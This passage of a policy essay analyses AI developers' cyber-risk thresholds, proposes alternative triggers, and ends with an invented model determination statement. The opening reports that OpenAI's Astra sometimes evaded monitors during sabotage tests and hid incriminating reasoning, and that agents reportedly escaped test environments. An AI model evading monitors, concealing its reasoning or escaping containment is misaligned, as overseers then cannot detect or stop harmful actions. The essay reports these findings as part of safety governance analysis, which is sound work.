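OpenAI said it went ahead so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers did. It also cited tests suggesting that Astra was better than Sol at respecting security limits, and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions. However, it disclosed evidence against relying too heavily on that monitoring. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded, and it was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

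Critics questioned the timing and extent of the slowdown. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, so the company was relying on containment that kept failing. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause.

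Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the safeguards would also block some legitimate defensive work by businesses and agencies. That loss belongs in *D*, and it grows if attackers can get similar help elsewhere.

### Whether OpenAI has revised the framework

As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August the company promised to "evolve" it. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new training practices as still in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, explains the company's safeguards from training to release.

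The September guidelines could make the human-absence clause less important. OpenAI now thinks developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. If every such run needs one, a model that falls just short of Critical would no longer escape scrutiny during training. OpenAI would still need thresholds to decide how strong the safeguards must be.

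### Four replacements for a yes-or-no clause

| Replacement | What it measures better | When it fires | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human minutes and skill per success | How many attacks one person could run, and who could run them | Before full autonomy, if the limit is above zero | Add needless human work, or hide necessary work in the harness |
| Cost per success | Whether an attack is affordable, counting failures | Early or late, depending on prices | Choose inflated prices or unusually hard targets |
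| Uplift or autonomy | Danger from models that need a skilled user | When the earlier of the two results arrives | Run a weak trial, or replace "or" with "and" |
| Doubled rate of progress | The acceleration itself, with or without people | Late, unless forecasts count | Pick a fast baseline period or favourable benchmarks |

Measuring the minutes of human work per successful attack shows progress that a yes-or-no clause misses. Suppose one model needs 600 minutes of a specialist's time, its successor needs 90, and the next needs 20 minutes from someone with no training. None of the three meets a clause that requires no human involvement at all. A limit of 60 minutes would catch the third, and recording skill separately would show that specialists were no longer necessary.

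This measure handles preparation poorly because the result depends on how many successes share the preparation time. If specialists spend 300 hours on a harness, that adds 1,800 minutes to each success when the harness produces ten, but only 18 when attackers share it and it produces a thousand. A developer should report preparation separately and state how many attacks it expects the harness to be used for. The measure also fails when no attack succeeds. After 20 hours of help and no successes, a tester can report only that 1,200 minutes were not enough.

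Cost per success is the total spent on labour and computing, including failed attempts, divided by the number of successes. If ten runs cost $400 each, staff spend five hours in total helping at $100 an hour, and four runs succeed, each success costs $1,125 ((4,000 + 500) ÷ 4). An assessor can compare that with the price of hiring people to do the same job, unless the job needs expertise that nobody will sell. OpenAI reports that Irregular estimated Astra's cost per successful solution at about a third of Sol's, assuming that both models cost the same per token (the unit of text that developers charge for).

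A developer sets its own prices, so the threshold should use a fixed public price for computing. Even then, falling hardware prices could move an old model past the threshold even if its capabilities stayed the same. The risk would really have changed, but a developer that had already released the model's weights couldn't withdraw it.

A paired trigger is met by either uplift or autonomy. OpenAI's Critical tier for biology already works this way, with an expert condition for uplift and a laboratory condition for autonomy. A cyber version would catch a model that triples experts' success rate but can't finish an attack alone. Measuring uplift would still require slow human trials, so a developer might learn about it only after release.

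The word "or" is essential. After OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the Midas Project accused the company of not following its own framework, Fortune reported (Nolan, 2026). The framework lists safeguards against misalignment for models with High cyber capability. OpenAI argued that these applied only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model hadn't shown. Under that reading, the safeguards don't apply until a model has both abilities.

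Using two triggers also lowers the rate of misses and raises the rate of false alarms. If each test misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and the errors are independent, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If each wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, at least one will do so almost 10% of the time. Two triggers are therefore worthwhile when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

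Outcome triggers don't require deciding who did the work, but they can fire very late. OpenAI calls its speed condition for self-improvement a "lagging indicator". Its example is a generation of progress in four weeks, at a pace sustainable for several months. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm this, about three new generations could arrive before the trigger fired. Anthropic's version also counts expected acceleration, so the company could act in November before confirming a doubling. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, an outcome trigger would fire only after the harm had occurred.

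For cyber and biology, the best replacement is probably a threshold with two alternative triggers, which allows a small amount of unskilled help. In cybersecurity, it could read: "The model meets this threshold if a person with no security training can use it to compromise at least five of ten listed targets with no more than 60 minutes of their own time per success, or if it raises experts' success rate on those targets by at least 20 percentage points." These numbers are illustrations, and a developer should derive its own from an estimate of marginal risk. Cost per success would be useful supporting evidence. For AI research, it is better to base the trigger on a forecast of faster progress than to wait until researchers become unnecessary.

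A developer that changes its threshold should apply both the old and new versions to at least one model. Otherwise nobody will know whether a different rating comes from a change in the model or in the threshold.

### A model statement of determination

In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI didn't say which of the two Critical conditions determined its decision or how confident it was. The following statement, written for an invented company and model, includes both details and applies OpenAI's exploit condition.

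> Example AI finds that Model M has reached Critical in cybersecurity under the exploit condition. We did not assess the campaign condition. We used the no-expertise counting rule, which we fixed on 2 March, before testing. After the first prompt, staff could restart machines and type "continue", but could not give technical help. An outside assessor drew eight target products at random from a published list of 20. All standard protections were on, with security updates no more than 30 days old. There were no live defenders, and we do not read "hardened" as including them. We ran five attempts per target, 40 in total, each with a 72-hour limit. Seventeen succeeded, across six targets, and fourteen of those involved no human message or restart. We count two runs that a power fault interrupted as failures. Staff spent 85 minutes on restarts across all runs, or five minutes per success, and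 needed no security skill. Engineers spent 60 hours on the harness before the draw, and specialists spent 20 hours checking results afterwards. We treat six products as "many", but a reader could reasonably require more. We read "all severity levels" as including the most severe, which four of the exploits were. We are 85% confident in the finding under the no-expertise rule and 75% confident under the strict rule. We have not measured uplift to experts, so this finding does not estimate total added risk. The advisory group voted six to one for Critical; the dissenting member did not consider six products "many". The chief executive accepted the recommendation on 20 April. Development stops until the board committee confirms that the required safeguards work. An outside assessor will repeat ten runs by 20 May, and we will publish any disagreement.
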